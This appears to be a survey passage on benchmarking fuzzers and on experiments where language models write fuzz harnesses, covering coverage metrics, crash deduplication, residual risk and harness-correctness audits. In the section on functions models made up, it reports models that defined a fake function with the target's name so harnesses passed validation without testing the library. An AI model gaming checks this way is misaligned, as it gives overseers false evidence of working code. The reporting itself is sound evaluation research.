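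Some papers ran each fuzzer too few times for their statistical test to find a significant difference. The usual test is Mann–Whitney, which checks whether one group's results tend to rank above the other's. With three runs per fuzzer, the two fuzzers' results can be ordered in 20 ways, and in two of these all of one fuzzer's results rank above all of the other's. Even that outcome has a 10% probability of happening by chance, so the test can't meet the usual 5% threshold. Schloegel and colleagues found that 15% of the papers applied this test to five or fewer runs.

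### Coverage as a stand-in for bugs

Bugs are so rare that counting them often fails to separate good tools from bad ones. Böhme and colleagues ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each, for 23 hours per run. They had chosen versions with unusually many known bugs, but no fuzzer found a bug in seven of the programs. Coverage at least gives every run a score, and a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs.

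"On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking" found a very strong correlation between coverage and bugs found, above 0.9 on average. But the ranking of fuzzers by coverage had a correlation of only about 0.5 with their ranking by bugs found, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage usually found fewer bugs on 10% to 20% of programs.

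These results are compatible because the first correlation was measured over time for each fuzzer. Total coverage and total bugs can only rise during a run, so they tend to rise together. This doesn't imply that a fuzzer with more coverage is better at finding bugs. Reaching a faulty line often doesn't expose the fault, as with the web-server function that divided by zero for only one value.

Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, suspected that the bug counts were also too noisy to give a stable ranking. To test this, they split a set of harnesses into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the rankings agreed:

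agreement = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of fuzzers and *d* is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. If three fuzzers rank 1, 2, 3 on one half and 1, 3, 2 on the other, the agreement is 0.5. Madadi and colleagues averaged the agreement over up to 10,000 splits. They used both the earlier study's data from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, and new runs on Magma, a benchmark whose makers put 138 old bugs back into newer versions of programs.

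| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

When the harnesses were split into two halves, coverage on one half predicted the fuzzers' bug ranking on the other at least as well as bug counts did, and much better on FuzzBench. With only one harness in each half, the agreement between the two bug rankings on FuzzBench was 0.07, so knowing which fuzzer found more bugs with one harness is almost no help in predicting which will find more with another.

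This is good evidence for using coverage to compare fuzzers, but coverage may well be less reliable for comparing harnesses. Both studies gave every fuzzer the same harnesses, while a test of harness writing changes the harness and keeps the fuzzer the same. A harness that calls functions in the wrong order can run error-handling code that a correct one would seldom reach, which raises its coverage and may also cause crashes that no real program would have. The higher coverage that Google reported for its model-written tinyxml2 harnesses shows that they ran more code, but not that they used the library correctly.

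The highest coverage a harness could achieve is also unknown, because no method can decide in general whether a piece of code is reachable (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023, *Reachable Coverage*). A harness that covers 30% of a library may have run nearly all the code it could reach, or only a small part of it.

### Counting bugs when crashes repeat

A fuzzer reports crashing inputs, and one bug can produce thousands of them. AFL treats a crash as new if it takes an edge (a jump from one block of code to another) that no earlier crash took, or skips one that all earlier crashes took. Klees and colleagues found 57,142 crashes that were unique by this rule in cxxfilt, a program that decodes names in compiled C++ code. They built 812 later versions of the program and ran every input on each version to see which change stopped the crash. Nine fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs.

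Grouping crashes by the last three functions on the call stack worked better but still produced 595 groups for the nine bugs. About 16% of the groups also contained crashes from more than one bug. One bug had caused only two crashes, and both were grouped with crashes from other bugs, so an evaluator who kept one crash per group could have missed it.

Both mistakes are easy to make because the call stack shows where a program failed, not why. *FirmReBugger* (2026) gives examples from firmware, the software built into devices. In one, a hardware signal arrives slightly later on the second run, so an extra function appears on the stack and one bug looks like two. In another, two different buffers overflow into the same variable, so two bugs look like one. *GPTrace* (2025) measures overcounting for each bug as the number of groups that contain its crashes, minus one. Of the older tools it tested,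 Crashwalk made far too many groups, while DeFault and Igor made too few.

These errors can change which tool appears better. Schloegel and colleagues re-examined MemLock, a fuzzer for bugs that exhaust memory, on three programs. MemLock had found significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL, but tracing the crashes to their causes showed that AFL had found four bugs and MemLock three.

Counting bugs accurately takes manual review as well as software. Böhme and colleagues used an automatic method to reduce 341,595 bug reports to 409 groups. Two software engineers then reviewed the groups and found 235 distinct bugs, so the automatic count was 74% too high.

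Researchers often cite the number of CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, credited to their tool, but this number is an unreliable measure of how many bugs the tool found. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs from 35 papers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and 26% still had no public details. Six of the CVEs credited to MemLock referred to a single bug.

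### When a run finds nothing

A fuzzing run without a crash might mean that the library is sound, that the harness is poor, or that the fuzzer needed more time. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme borrowed a method from ecology to estimate how much a run has left to find. The method treats each input as a sample and each path through the program as a species. If a run keeps reaching new paths, it has probably missed many others, just as an ecologist who keeps finding new species has probably missed many.

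Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define residual risk, *r*, as the probability that the next input triggers a bug that the run has not yet found. Nobody can measure this directly without knowing the bugs, so they place it below two quantities that are easier to estimate:

*r* ≤ *m* ≤ *U*

*m* is the probability that the next input reveals anything new, whether code or a bug, and *U* is the expected number of new things it reveals. The standard method, the Good–Turing estimator, divides the number of pieces of code that exactly one input has run by the total number of inputs. In an example from *STADS*, the estimated probability that the next input would reveal a new path after 100 hours was about 1 in 50 million.

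The Good–Turing estimate can be much too high. In Lee and Böhme's hypothetical program, the hundredth input takes a rare route through about 1,000 blocks of code. The number of blocks that only one input has run jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Their alternative counts the inputs that ran at least one block no other input ran. Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's median error was one fifth of the standard method's.

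The estimate can also be too low, because coverage-guided fuzzers build on what they have found and so become more likely to hit a particular bug as they run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that estimators designed for purely random fuzzing substantially understate the risk for these fuzzers. An engineer might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the risk falls to the estimated level.

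Even a perfect estimate would apply only to one combination of fuzzer, harness and sanitizer. The hypothetical harness that passes on only the first 16 bytes of each image would soon run out of new code to reach, and its estimated risk would fall towards zero even though the faulty length check was still in the library. The estimate also assumes that inputs come from the fuzzer, whereas an attacker chooses them deliberately. These methods don't apply to a language model that reads a program and reports no flaws, because it hasn't drawn the long series of random samples that they need.

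### Precision and recall

For discovery, evaluators can count correct and incorrect reports. Let *TP* (true positives) be the reports that describe real flaws, *FP* (false positives) the reports that do not, and *FN* (false negatives) the real flaws that the model failed to report. Then:

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

The formulas for precision and recall require a verdict on every report, a complete list of flaws, and no duplicate reports. Tests on real programs rarely meet all these conditions.

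Suppose a program has 10 known flaws and a model submits 30 reports. Four reports each match a different known flaw. Reviewers confirm six others as new flaws and reject five, and nobody has reviewed the remaining 15.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on known flaws | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Precision if every unreviewed report is wrong | (4 + 6) / 30 | 33% |
| Precision if every unreviewed report is right | (4 + 6 + 15) / 30 | 83% |
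| Precision among reports with a verdict | (4 + 6) / 15 | 67% |
| Recall over all flaws | Real flaws found / unknown total | Cannot be computed |

The evaluator can be certain only that precision lies between 33% and 83%. The 67% figure is a fair estimate for all 30 reports only if the 15 with a verdict are typical of the rest. If reviewers started with the most convincing reports, a larger share of the others are probably wrong. An automatic scorer that accepted only matches with the known list would give a precision of 4/30, or 13%, and count six real discoveries as errors.

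The evaluator can calculate an upper bound on recall over all flaws. The model missed six known flaws. If all 15 unreviewed reports are real and new, it found 25 of at least 31 flaws, so its recall is at most 81%. But the program might also contain hundreds of flaws that neither the model nor anyone else has noticed, so there is no useful lower bound.

The 40% recall on known flaws may not hold for all flaws, because the known ones are those that earlier tools and people found. If they were a random sample, the 10 confirmed finds would suggest a total of about 25. But Böhme and colleagues warn that lists of known flaws favour the tools that helped to compile them and undervalue tools good at finding what others missed. If fuzzers compiled the list, a model good at finding logic errors could find many real flaws and still score badly. On the other hand, flaws already found may be easier to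 find than the rest, in which case 40% would be too high.

Duplicates change these figures too. If the six new reports describe only two underlying flaws, the model has found six distinct flaws rather than 10. Its precision among reports with a verdict is still 67% if each report is counted, but falls to 6/11, or 55%, if the evaluator merges the duplicates and the five rejected reports remain separate. If two of the four matching reports describe the same known flaw, recall on known flaws falls from 40% to 30%. Klees and colleagues count two crashes as one bug if the same minimal fix stops both. The rule is clear, but an evaluator cannot apply it to a new flaw until somebody has written the fix.

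## Controlled experiments on writing harnesses

In a controlled experiment on harness writing, an evaluator gives a model a fixed list of library functions, asks for a harness for each, and counts how many harnesses pass automatic checks. In a December 2025 comparison, the best system wrote passing harnesses for more than 80% of functions. But a harness can pass the usual checks without testing the library at all, so the most useful experiments also measured how well the passing harnesses test it.

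### The usual cycle and its checks

Most systems work in a cycle of four steps, which Yang and colleagues call generation, compilation, fixing and validation. The model writes a harness and the system compiles it. If compilation fails, the model receives the error messages and tries to fix the code. Once the harness compiles, the system validates it and sends any failure back to the model to fix. The cycle ends when the harness passes validation or the model has used all its allowed repair attempts.

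The validation step usually checks whether the harness calls its target, survives a run of 30 to 60 seconds under a fuzzer, and raises coverage.

Rejecting harnesses that crash is reasonable in these experiments, even though fuzzing is meant to find crashes. The functions mostly come from projects that OSS-Fuzz has already fuzzed heavily, so a crash in the first minute probably comes from a mistake in the harness. The rule does discard some good harnesses. *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (Lyu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes PromptFuzz, a system with a stricter version of the rule, which discarded every harness that caused a sanitizer report, wherever the error was. The paper reports that this removed many harnesses that misused the library, and occasionally one that had triggered a real bug.

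A harness can also pass while testing very little, like the one that gives the hypothetical image library only 16 bytes of each file. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from the compression library zlib. A harness called the main compression function and passed, but it never supplied the optional file header, so the code that handles headers never ran. The fuzzer could not have reached that code by changing its input, because whether the code ran depended on which functions the harness called beforehand.

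### Eighty-six functions and the models of 2023

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment of this kind in *How Effective Are They?*. They chose 86 functions from 30 C projects in OSS-Fuzz. Each was the main target of an existing harness, so it was worth fuzzing and could be fuzzed. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, wrote 736,430 harnesses for these functions, at a cost of more than $8,000.

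The validation went beyond the usual checks. It began by fuzzing the projects with their existing harnesses for ten processor-days to find real bugs, so that a harness would not fail validation for finding one of them. It also included handwritten tests for individual functions. A test for each of the 86 functions checked whether the harness called it, but for 29 of them this was not enough. For example, some harnesses passed the fuzzer's data to the library as a file name instead of as the file's contents, and others left out a function that the target depends on.

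Zhang and colleagues counted a function as solved if at least one harness passed, usually out of 40 independent attempts. GPT-4 produced the best result. At the same randomness setting, its scores varied with the information it received.

| What GPT-4 received | Attempts | Functions solved, of 86 |
|---|---|---|
| The function's name | 1 | 9 |
| The function's name | 40 | 30 |
| Its declaration (name and argument types) | 40 | 41 |
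| Declaration and documentation | 40 | 40 |
| Declaration and an example of code that calls it | 40 | 63 |
| Declaration, then feedback on errors | 40 | 57 |
| A mix of all these, with feedback on errors | 40 | 78 |

Usage examples helped far more than documentation. Thirty-seven of the functions had no documentation, and the documentation for the rest tended to describe what a function does without explaining how to prepare its arguments. The best examples came from the project's own tests and sample programs. For instance, the graph library igraph by default shuts down the program when it receives bad input, which a fuzzer treats as a crash. The function's declaration doesn't show this, but some of the library's unit tests turn the behaviour off.

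The top score of 91% also doesn't reflect the many failed attempts. On average across all combinations of model, information and randomness setting, 45% of the solved functions took more than ten attempts per working harness. Most of the benefit of repetition came in the first few rounds, and Zhang and colleagues recommend stopping at six.

To find out what made a function hard, they stripped a working harness for each function down to the minimum and counted the distinct library functions, constants, branches and loops that remained. The models succeeded less often on functions with higher counts. Every combination failed on the same five functions. One was in tmux, a program that divides a terminal into several screens. Its harness must first construct a consistent set of sessions, windows and panes. Others were networking functions that need a live server or client to communicate with.

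Zhang and colleagues then compared the models' harnesses with those in OSS-Fuzz. For 53 functions that both GPT-4 and the open model WizardCoder had solved, they fuzzed each harness for 24 hours, five times, with two fuzzers. For most functions, the models' harnesses matched or beat the OSS-Fuzz harnesses on coverage and number of distinct crashes.

This comparison favours the models in several ways. It leaves out the functions that either model failed on. It also combines all of a model's successful harnesses for a function into one, after handwritten tests had already removed the bad ones. Zhang and colleagues say that false crashes would have swamped the results with only automatic checks. The OSS-Fuzz harnesses also had to start from an empty corpus, although Google recommends good starting inputs.

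Comparing harnesses by crashes also misses one strength of the human-written ones. For 15 of the 78 functions that GPT-4 solved, the OSS-Fuzz harness also checked that the library's output was correct, for instance by comparing the outputs of two functions that should agree. None of the models' harnesses did this, so they would miss logic errors.

### Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen

Google was working on the same problem with a more practical aim. Its *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) reported that a model had written a harness for OpenSSL that rediscovered a known flaw in code no earlier harness had covered. Google also promised a public framework for such experiments, and released it as OSS-Fuzz-Gen in January 2024. At first the framework repaired only harnesses that failed to compile, and people checked the rest by hand. Zhang's group added code that detects and repairs harnesses that fail when they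 run.

According to the project's description, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *oss-fuzz-gen*, the framework scores a harness on whether it compiles, whether it crashes, how much code it covers, and how many lines it covers that the project's human-written harnesses do not. The last measure is useful because a correct harness adds nothing if an existing one already covers the same code, and the pass rates in Zhang and colleagues' experiment do not show when this happens.

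In a January 2024 trial with more than 1,300 tasks from 297 projects, OSS-Fuzz-Gen produced a valid harness for 160 projects. A harness counted as valid if it increased coverage by any amount, which is a low bar for a whole project. By November, Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported coverage gains in 272 projects and more than 370,000 newly covered lines.

The percentages are harder to interpret than the line counts. The largest gain was in oneDNN, a machine-learning library, where the old harnesses covered 77 lines and the new ones covered 5,434, an increase of about 7,000%. But the framework records oneDNN's total size as only 210 lines, because it counts only the code compiled with the old harnesses. The new lines are a real gain, but the percentage is so large mostly because the old harnesses included so little of the library.

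Counting newly covered lines also understates what some harnesses add, because code that was already covered can still contain bugs. Google found a new vulnerability in cJSON, a data-format library, in a function that a human-written harness was already fuzzing.

### Functions that models made up

In December 2025, Yang and colleagues reused 85 of the 86 functions from the 2023 experiment, leaving one out because its project failed to build. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3.2, with three attempts per function. A harness had to pass both the usual checks and Zhang and colleagues' handwritten tests.

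With little more than the function's declaration, the models solved between 42 and 50 functions. With the library's header files, which list its functions and data types, and examples of code that calls the function, they solved between 57 and 67. No other kind of information helped any model more. With the function's own source code, for example, they solved only 53 to 60. Like GPT-4 two years earlier, the newer models could evidently write C but often did not know how a particular project's functions were meant to be used.

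Some of the harnesses that passed did not test the library. When a model could not work out how to call the real function, it sometimes defined its own function with the same name inside the harness and called that instead. Such a harness compiles, calls a function with the right name and runs without crashing, so Yang and colleagues added a check that rejects any harness whose code defines a function with the target's name.

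| Model | Little context: passes without the check | Fabricated | Passes with the check | Headers and examples: passes without the check | Fabricated | Passes with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 6 | 50 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56 | 10 | 49 | 70 | 5 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61 | 24 | 42 | 70 | 23 | 57 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 57 | 13 | 49 | 64 | 3 | 61 |

The missing check had changed the ranking as well as the scores. With little context, DeepSeek had the most passes of the four models, but 24 of its 61 were fabricated, and with the check it had the fewest. With better information, Claude and Qwen had almost no fabricated passes, but DeepSeek had about as many as before. Since there were only 85 functions, differences of two or three in this table could easily be chance, but DeepSeek's fall is too large to be explained that way.

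Besides removing bad harnesses, the check led to more genuine ones, because the model had to try again after each rejection and sometimes wrote a genuine harness the next time. With headers and examples, the check raised DeepSeek's genuine successes from 47 to 57.

The check searches only for the target's name, so it would miss an invented helper function in a harness that compiles. In a harness for the DNS server BIND, a model invented a function to prepare the data that the real target needed, though that harness did not compile.

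### Success within three attempts

Yang and colleagues applied these lessons in HarnessAgent, a system that lets the model look up definitions, header files and existing calls as it works, instead of giving it a fixed set of information. The system also tries to identify whether the harness or the project's build settings caused a failed build.

They tested it on new functions, one from each of 65 C and 178 C++ projects, taken from OSS-Fuzz-Gen's own task list. Their measure was success within *k* attempts:

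success within *k* attempts = functions with at least one passing harness in the first *k* attempts / all functions

The experiment compared HarnessAgent with OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Sherpa (which leaves the whole job to OpenAI's Codex agent), and a reconstruction of Zhang and colleagues' method made for the experiment. It also included a stripped-down HarnessAgent in which the model saw only error messages. All the methods had the check for fabricated functions.

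| Method | C, 1 attempt | C, 3 attempts | C++, 1 attempt | C++, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessAgent | 72% | 88% | 61% | 81% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 55% | 69% | 52% | 64% |
| HarnessAgent with error messages only | 46% | 60% | 39% | 55% |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 46% | 55% | 39% | 54% |
| Sherpa | 17% | 18% | 24% | 25% |

HarnessAgent solved 88% of the C functions within three attempts. If every function had the same 72% chance of being solved on each attempt, it would have solved 98%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in functions that were hard for it every time, and more attempts would probably bring only small gains.

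More attempts also give a bad harness more chances to pass. If each attempt at a function independently has a 5% chance of producing a useless harness that the checks accept, the chance of at least one such pass is 14% over three attempts and 87% over 40. Zhang and colleagues could allow 40 attempts because they had written tests for each of their functions. Those tests were specific to the original 86 functions, so they could do little to protect the results on the new list.

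However, Yang and colleagues fuzzed the harnesses for a full hour and measured coverage only inside the target function. Total coverage can be misleading because a harness's setup and cleanup also run library code. Of the harnesses HarnessAgent wrote, 75.0% increased coverage of the target function and 12.5% never reached it. The rest either reached it without covering anything new or crashed, and inspection showed that all the crashes came from mistakes in the harnesses.

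So about a quarter of the passing harnesses made no progress on their targets, which a pass was supposed to guarantee. HarnessAgent had a passing harness for 202 of the 243 functions. If each function counts once, about 150 of them, or 62%, had a harness that made progress on its target. The same calculation for Zhang and colleagues' method, where 69.2% of harnesses increased the target's coverage, gives about 45%. HarnessAgent still leads, but 62% is a better estimate than 81% or 88% of how often it produced a useful harness.

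Even 62% may be too high for an arbitrary function, because Yang and colleagues started with a list of 336 projects and dropped those that would not build, as well as functions that a harness could not easily call. The model was small, though, and stronger ones are now available.

HarnessAgent costs more than the other methods because its model reads so much code. Model fees for the test were $35.73 for HarnessAgent, $9.86 for Zhang and colleagues' method and $6.46 for OSS-Fuzz-Gen. HarnessAgent's fees were still only about 20 cents per function solved.

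The models also differed more when they had tools for looking things up. On the C functions, the four models' first-attempt success rates ranged from 37% to 46% with error messages alone, and from 46% (Qwen) to 72% (GPT-5 Mini) with HarnessAgent's tools. Yang and colleagues conclude that skill in using tools matters more for this task than what a model already knows. Their C++ results support this, since Qwen did better than GPT-5 Mini without the tools and much worse with them.

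Finally, they used HarnessAgent to look for new bugs in the latest versions of 11 libraries. A model picked the functions that seemed most relevant to security, up to 300 per library, and HarnessAgent wrote working harnesses for 1,854 of these 2,261 functions. Fuzzing with each harness for an hour found 15 real bugs in total, most of which developers have since fixed, and produced 43 false findings. This is a precision of 26%, and about one real bug for every 124 harnesses.

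The false findings were unevenly spread across libraries. The networking library libpcap had nine false findings and no real bugs, and the image library libtiff had 11 false findings and one real bug. In most cases the harness called an internal function in a way the rest of the library never would, for example before the necessary setup or with the wrong buffer size. All these harnesses had passed validation, so passing a one-minute run is weak evidence that a harness uses a library correctly.

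### Systems that choose their own targets

Many newer systems receive a whole library instead of a single function and choose what to test. PromptFuzz prompts a model to write code that uses a particular combination of functions, then changes the combination according to which code remains uncovered. According to *MASFuzzer* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), CKGFuzzer chooses functions from a map of which functions call which, and PromeFuzz groups functions that seem related by their types, location and meaning. MASFuzzer itself looks for sequences in which one function's result can serve as the next one's input. FuzzAgent uses AI agents to examine the uncovered code and work out which functions would lead to it.

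| System | What it tests | Test set | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessAgent | One given function at a time | 243 functions | Share of functions with a passing harness within three attempts |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | One function at a time | Over 1,300 tasks in 297 projects | Lines that human-written harnesses do not cover |
| PromptFuzz | Combinations chosen by coverage | 14 libraries | Branch coverage relative to OSS-Fuzz and an older tool |
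| MASFuzzer | Sequences of compatible functions | 12 libraries | Branches covered in 24 hours, averaged over ten runs |
| FuzzAgent | Functions that lead to uncovered code | 20 libraries | Branches covered, averaged over five sets of harnesses and five runs of each |

(A branch is one of the directions a program can take at a decision point.) These scores cannot be ranked together. Success rates depend on what a system counts as a pass and on how freely it discards harnesses. In one later test, PromptFuzz kept under 13% of the harnesses it generated. That would be a very poor result for HarnessAgent, but PromptFuzz normally discards most of what it generates. Coverage figures depend on the library version, the length of the run and the starting inputs. Sheng and colleagues, for instance, report the median of ten 10-minute runs that started from an empty corpus.

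The same system can score very differently in two studies. PromeFuzz covered 1,985 branches of zlib in FuzzAgent's evaluation but an average of 1,334 in MASFuzzer's. The two studies used different versions of zlib and of the DeepSeek model, but the 49% gap is larger than the lead MASFuzzer reports over PromeFuzz on any of its 12 libraries.

The FuzzAgent study offers the best evidence on this problem because it reran five rival sources of harnesses under the same rules. PromeFuzz had reported 1.22 times the coverage of PromptFuzz. In the rerun, it reached 0.95 times PromptFuzz's coverage on the 15 libraries both could handle, and was ahead on only five of them.

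Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in how the model writes harnesses. The earlier comparison used only one generated set of harnesses per library. The researchers had each system generate five sets per library and fuzzed each set five times. They then calculated the variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) that came from generating the harnesses and from fuzzing with them.

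| System | Variation between sets of harnesses | Variation between fuzzing runs of the same set |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzAgent | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| PromeFuzz | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| PromptFuzz | 13.0% | 2.6% |

Repeating only the fuzzing therefore misses most of the randomness, and a 10% gap between two models on one library could disappear if both wrote their harnesses again.

But chance probably does not explain the whole reversal, because random differences partly cancel out over 15 libraries. A rough calculation from the spreads in the study suggests that chance would typically move the ratio by less than 0.1, and the two results differ by 0.27. Different models, library versions or tool setups could account for the rest. Three of the people who created FuzzAgent also created PromptFuzz, which did better in the rerun, so an independent repetition would be useful.

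A system's reported lead also depends on how a study combines results across libraries. Liu and colleagues average MASFuzzer's percentage gains over PromeFuzz on the 12 libraries and get 8.5%. Adding up the branches covered in all the libraries gives 5.4%, because zlib, a small library on which PromeFuzz did badly, raises the average a lot. FuzzAgent's headline lead over PromptFuzz is 73%, but this counts PromptFuzz as covering nothing in four libraries it could not handle. On the 15 libraries that every system completed, the lead is 48%.

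The ranking of two tools can depend on the metric. On the same 15 libraries, FuzzAgent's harnesses called fewer of the public functions than PromeFuzz's (76% versus 85%) but tested the code behind them more thoroughly, covering 51% of the branches versus 42%.

FuzzAgent also covered 45% more branches overall than the human-written harnesses in OSS-Fuzz. On OpenSSL, however, the human-written harnesses, which are unusually numerous, covered about twice as many branches as FuzzAgent's.

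Most of these comparisons also leave out the work of preparing a library for the system. Four doctoral students who recorded their time took about 5 hours to set up a new library for OSS-Fuzz-Gen, 8 for PromptFuzz and 12 for PromeFuzz. FuzzAgent did this work itself and completed all 100 of its runs without help, at an average of $3.17 in model fees per library. Sherpa, the agent that did so badly in Yang and colleagues' test, failed largely because it could not get its harnesses to build. Leaving the whole job to agents is evidently no longer a serious disadvantage, at least when they have tools designed for fuzzing.

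The choice of model matters more in some systems than in others. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-5 in MASFuzzer raised average coverage by only 0.16%, Liu and colleagues found. When Lyu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V3.2 with GLM-5.2 in FuzzAgent, total coverage rose by 18%, and by 59% on the data-exchange library protobuf. MASFuzzer tells the model exactly which functions to combine, which may leave a better model little room to improve coverage, while FuzzAgent's agents make many more of the decisions themselves.

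## Audits of harness correctness and false crashes

Most of the findings from HarnessAgent's harnesses came from mistakes in the harnesses, although all the harnesses had passed the usual automatic checks. Several groups have tried to measure correctness more directly, by examining the harness's code or by tracing each crash to its cause. The most thorough audit used QuartetFuzz, a system Sheng and colleagues presented in May 2026, and found mistakes in about one in eleven of the human-written harnesses it examined.

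### How a passing harness can be wrong

Some harness mistakes cause crashes that no real program would have. Lyu and colleagues, who built FuzzAgent, describe a model-written harness for the video library libaom. One byte of the fuzzer's input determines which of two image formats is used, and the colour data takes up four times as much space in one as in the other. The harness always reserves memory for the smaller format, so when the byte selects the larger one, the encoder reads past the end of a buffer and AddressSanitizer reports an error six functions deep in the library. The harness looks conventional and calls only public functions, and the rule it breaks is in a file that the crash report doesn't mention. PromeFuzz, which asks a model to judge each crash, misclassified this crash as a library bug.

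False crashes are a particular risk when a harness calls an internal function directly. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LibRaw, a library that reads photographs from digital cameras. One of LibRaw's internal functions requires a complete image structure but does not check for one. The harness passed it a buffer of random bytes, which could be too small to hold such a structure, so the function crashed. If the rest of LibRaw always supplies a valid structure, nobody can cause this crash by opening a photograph.

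Other mistakes keep the fuzzer away from the code it should test. A human-written harness for the text layout library harfbuzz had a one-character error that made it read the address of a pointer instead of the data it pointed to, so the fuzzer's bytes never reached the library. Fixing the error raised line coverage 29-fold. A harness for the graphics library cairo called two functions meant for PDF output while drawing on an ordinary image. Cairo recorded an error and skipped the drawing code the harness was supposed to test. Both harnesses compiled and ran in OSS-Fuzz, and neither mistake caused a crash that would have revealed it.

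### Four conditions for a correct harness

Sheng and colleagues define a correct harness by four conditions, which QuartetFuzz checks while it writes a harness and before any long fuzzing run.

| Condition | What it requires | How QuartetFuzz checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound logic | The harness has no bugs of its own, such as memory leaks or data left over from the previous input | Runs the harness on inputs designed to break it, with sanitizers |
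| Correct use of the library | The harness calls functions in an allowed order, with valid arguments, and handles errors and cleanup properly | Has a model work out the library's rules, then watches the calls in a debugger |
| Respect for the public interface | Any crash could also happen through the library's public functions | Searches a map of which functions call which, or asks a model |
| Meaningful entry point | The function that receives the fuzzer's bytes leads to the feature under test and to code that could misuse memory | Searches the same map and counts risky operations |

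The formal version of the first condition is a rule for assigning blame:

if none of *R*(*b*₁), …, *R*(*b*ₙ) crashes, then *H*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ) must not crash

*H*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ) runs the harness on *n* inputs one after another in a single process, as a fuzzer does. *R*(*b*) repeats only the library calls that the harness made on input *b*, with the same arguments, in a fresh process. If the full run crashes but the calls are harmless by themselves, the rule attributes the crash to the harness.

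The rule can be wrong in both directions. If a harness gives the hypothetical image library too large a buffer size, repeating the call repeats the mistake, so *R* crashes too and the harness satisfies the rule. The second condition has to catch this mistake. Conversely, a library that leaks a little memory on every input would pass each separate replay, which does not check for leaks, but fail the full run, so the rule would attribute the failure to the harness. In practice, QuartetFuzz reports such leaks as library bugs, so it doesn't apply the rule literally.

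The second condition is that the harness's calls must form one of the call sequences permitted for each function. Libraries rarely document these sequences, so QuartetFuzz has a model infer them from header files, comments, tests and two or three places where real code calls the function. The model must cite a file and line number for every rule, which makes it harder to invent one.

The third condition is that a correct harness using only public functions could cause the same crash at the same place. Nobody can try every possible harness, so QuartetFuzz checks only whether any public function leads to the code. If none does, it uses an internal function instead and tries to keep as many of the library's own checks in the path as possible.

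For the fourth condition, QuartetFuzz scores how much risky code a function *f* can reach:

danger(*f*) = Σ unsafe(*g*) / *d*(*f*, *g*)

The score of a function *f* is the sum of Unsafe(*g*)/*d* over every function *g* within 20 calls of *f*, where Unsafe(*g*) is the number of pointer accesses and memory operations in *g*, and *d* is the number of calls between the two functions. If *f* directly calls a function with six such operations and reaches another six that are three calls away, it scores 6/1 + 6/3 = 8. A function passes if its score is above zero, which is very easy in C because pointers are so common. The score is more useful for ranking candidates. In five projects, the five highest-ranked features had yielded 10 bugs, while harnesses for the next five features in each project found only two failures, both caused by exhausting the machine's memory.

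Sheng and colleagues concede that no program can decide the four conditions from source code alone. They approximate the first two with 16 smaller checks. QuartetFuzz can test 12 of these by running the harness, and it decides the other four by reading code. The agent picks the checks that its harness looks most likely to fail and writes an input to try to make it fail each one. In the main experiment it made about four attempts per harness, so a harness that passes has withstood a few tests chosen by the model that wrote it. A model that misunderstands the library may write an incorrect harness and then choose tests that miss the error.

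Evaluators can also compare each harness with answers prepared by people. In *Orion*, Bazalii and Fleischer (2025) had other models judge GPT-4.1's harnesses against human-written notes on eight criteria. The harnesses were for two open-source libraries and one of NVIDIA's own device drivers. All of them called their target, but only 84.5% cleaned up properly and 67.7% did the necessary setup. The average over all eight criteria was 88.9%, which overstates how many harnesses were correct, because a harness needs to meet every criterion and at most 67.7% did. One library also supplied most of the cases. For the driver, whose code the model could not have seen in training, only 27.3% of the harnesses did the setup correctly.

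### An audit of 586 human-written harnesses

To test whether their checks work on real code, Sheng and colleagues ran them on 586 harnesses from 70 popular C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent about ten minutes on each harness, at a total cost of around $720. It applied only the conditions on logic and library use. It did not question the maintainers' choice of entry point, because they know their own code and may have good reasons to call an internal function.

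The agent found 53 violations (9.0% of the harnesses) in 28 projects. When the paper appeared, maintainers had confirmed 45 of them, and the other eight were awaiting review. Fixes had been merged for 35. The researchers withdrew one more report after a maintainer explained that the library already handled the case. If that report counts as a false positive, the audit's precision is between 83% (45 of 54) and 98% (53 of 54), depending on how many of the eight are confirmed.

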